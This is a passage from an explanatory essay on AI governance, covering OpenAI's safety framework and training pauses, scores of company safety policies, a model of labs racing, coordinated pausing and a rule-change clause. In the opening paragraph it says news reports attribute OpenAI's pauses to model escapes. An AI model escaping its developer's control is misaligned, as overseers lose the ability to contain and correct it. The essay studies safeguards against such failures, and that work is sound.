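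OpenAI did have a written rule. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires safeguards even during development once a model's capabilities reach a level called Critical. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The rule may have influenced the pauses, but news reports attribute them to the escapes. Waiting for an incident is a poor substitute for following a rule, because by then a safeguard has already failed. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published in advance what evidence would justify resuming.

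During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

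Under OpenAI's proposed training guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The automatic pause is the closest of these measures to a stopping rule, because it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to stop the run. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage, including deployment.

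#### Rules with room to manoeuvre

Most companies' written policies specify less than a stopping rule would. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in December 2025 that 9 of 12 policies had conditions for halting deployment and 8 had conditions for halting development. Both counts included a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause, and did not make clear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them appearing to fall behind.

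The scores depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, and they measure what companies have written rather than how they behave. OpenAI's pauses show that a company with a vague policy may still stop, but outsiders can't tell from such a policy when the company will stop or whether it should have stopped earlier. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not entirely because the field is new.

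### When rivals do not wait

A drug company that waits for more data may lose sales to a competitor, but the competitor's drug has to pass its own trials, and patients can switch later. Waiting rarely gives the competitor permanent power. An AI developer may fear that waiting would, because the first company to build a superintelligent system might keep its lead for good. Being careful also doesn't protect the developer from a rival's mistakes, since a catastrophe at one company could destroy the others too.

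Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both pressures. Three laboratories choose how much computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, by at least

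*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. Gan's figures give a threshold of 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If a common rule bound all three laboratories, the threshold would be *r*, or 0.25%, because none could gain on another and together they would take the whole risk into account. Racing laboratories therefore reject many delays that would benefit them all.

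| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

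In this model, labs would break a voluntary promise to follow the common rule, because each would gain by doing so. If only one slowed down, the others would slow only part of the way. The White House accord wouldn't slow the race either, because it doesn't limit how fast labs can go. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, they would probably delay publication or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

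The model illustrates how rivalry undermines restraint, but it doesn't measure how strong that effect is. Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, and took the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The companies race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

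The strength of this argument depends on which power a government is considering handing over. If a neighbouring country put an AI in charge of its electricity grid first, it might get cheaper electricity, but it would gain no control over other countries' grids. A government could therefore reject its own developer's system without much fear of the neighbour. If a rival first gave an AI control of its army or of the design of new AI systems, its head start might be impossible to overcome, and a rule that restrained only one side would be much harder to keep.

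### Pausing together

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early supporter of company policies like Anthropic's, warned that voluntary commitments were unlikely to be universal and were no substitute for regulation. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails its tests tell its rivals, who would then suspend work on similar models. The developer would fall less far behind by stopping, so it would have less reason to hide the result.

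The proposal has four versions: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or be required by law to pause. The proposal also recommends that developers plan other uses for idle computing power and avoid promising release dates. These are useful forms of precommitment. A company that has announced an October launch, for example, has a reason to approve the model in time for it.

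*Coordinated Pausing* leaves open which test results would trigger a pause and which models count as similar. It also warns that antitrust law could make it illegal for competitors to agree to hold back their products. Notifying developers through an independent auditor might reduce that problem.

If commitments take effect only once enough developers have signed, as under the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the first laboratory to sign loses little because it doesn't have to slow down until the others do. The Paris climate agreement worked this way and came into force after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. A low threshold would leave strong rivals outside, while requiring every developer to sign would give each a veto. The threshold should depend on the signatories' computing power, since ten small laboratories could sign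 without restraining the largest one.

An escape clause like Anthropic's would weaken such a contract. If every signatory could relax its safeguards whenever any rival did, one company that refused to sign could release all the others from their commitments. A better contract would require inspections, and long notice before a company left, so that nobody could withdraw and immediately race ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that even the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987.

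OpenAI now supports shared limits in principle. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with AI assistance, reports that its leaders want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds or how to pass the checks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI has a separate plan for international standards, which the company said would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. Without such requirements or a binding contract, a company could ignore standards it found inconvenient.

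### How to change a rule

Some rules should change. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were little more than chat programs, and it could not have known which tests would still be informative in 2026. Biogen assumed in its futility calculation that two trials would have similar results, and they didn't. But if a company can rewrite its rule as soon as it becomes hard to follow, the rule only describes how the company expects to behave.

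A government could allow for new knowledge by making the procedure for changing the rule harder to alter than the rule itself. The following clause would do this for the grid pilot.

Nobody may change the pass mark, the scoring or the length of a pilot after it has started. The regulator may end a pilot early for safety, but may not pass the system early. Anyone may propose a change for later pilots. The regulator publishes the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons and a list of the relevant results that it and the proposer have seen. A change that makes passing harder applies from the next pilot, but one that makes it easier needs a vote of the legislature and applies only to pilots that start at least a year later. A system that has failed can pass only in a new pilot, where its earlier results do not count.

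The original draft let the regulator change the criterion for the remaining weeks of a pilot, which is too lenient. Pfizer could justify changing its plan during a trial because the people deciding didn't know which group was doing better, but in the grid pilot everyone would know. The ban on changes during a pilot also protects the developer from a nervous regulator who might raise the pass mark whenever a system came close to it.

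Under this clause, a developer in Biogen's position could argue that its system had failed for a reason unrelated to the system's quality. The developer might be right, and it could use the old data to design a better pilot, but the system would have to pass that pilot. A developer in Anthropic's position could argue that a threshold no longer made sense, but it would have to persuade the legislature and then wait.

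The legislature could still repeal the whole clause, since most legislatures can undo their own laws, but it would have to do so in public, after the failed result had appeared. Ministers would probably say the country couldn't wait another year. They could meanwhile return the system to the advice stage, which would give the country some of the benefit without giving up control.
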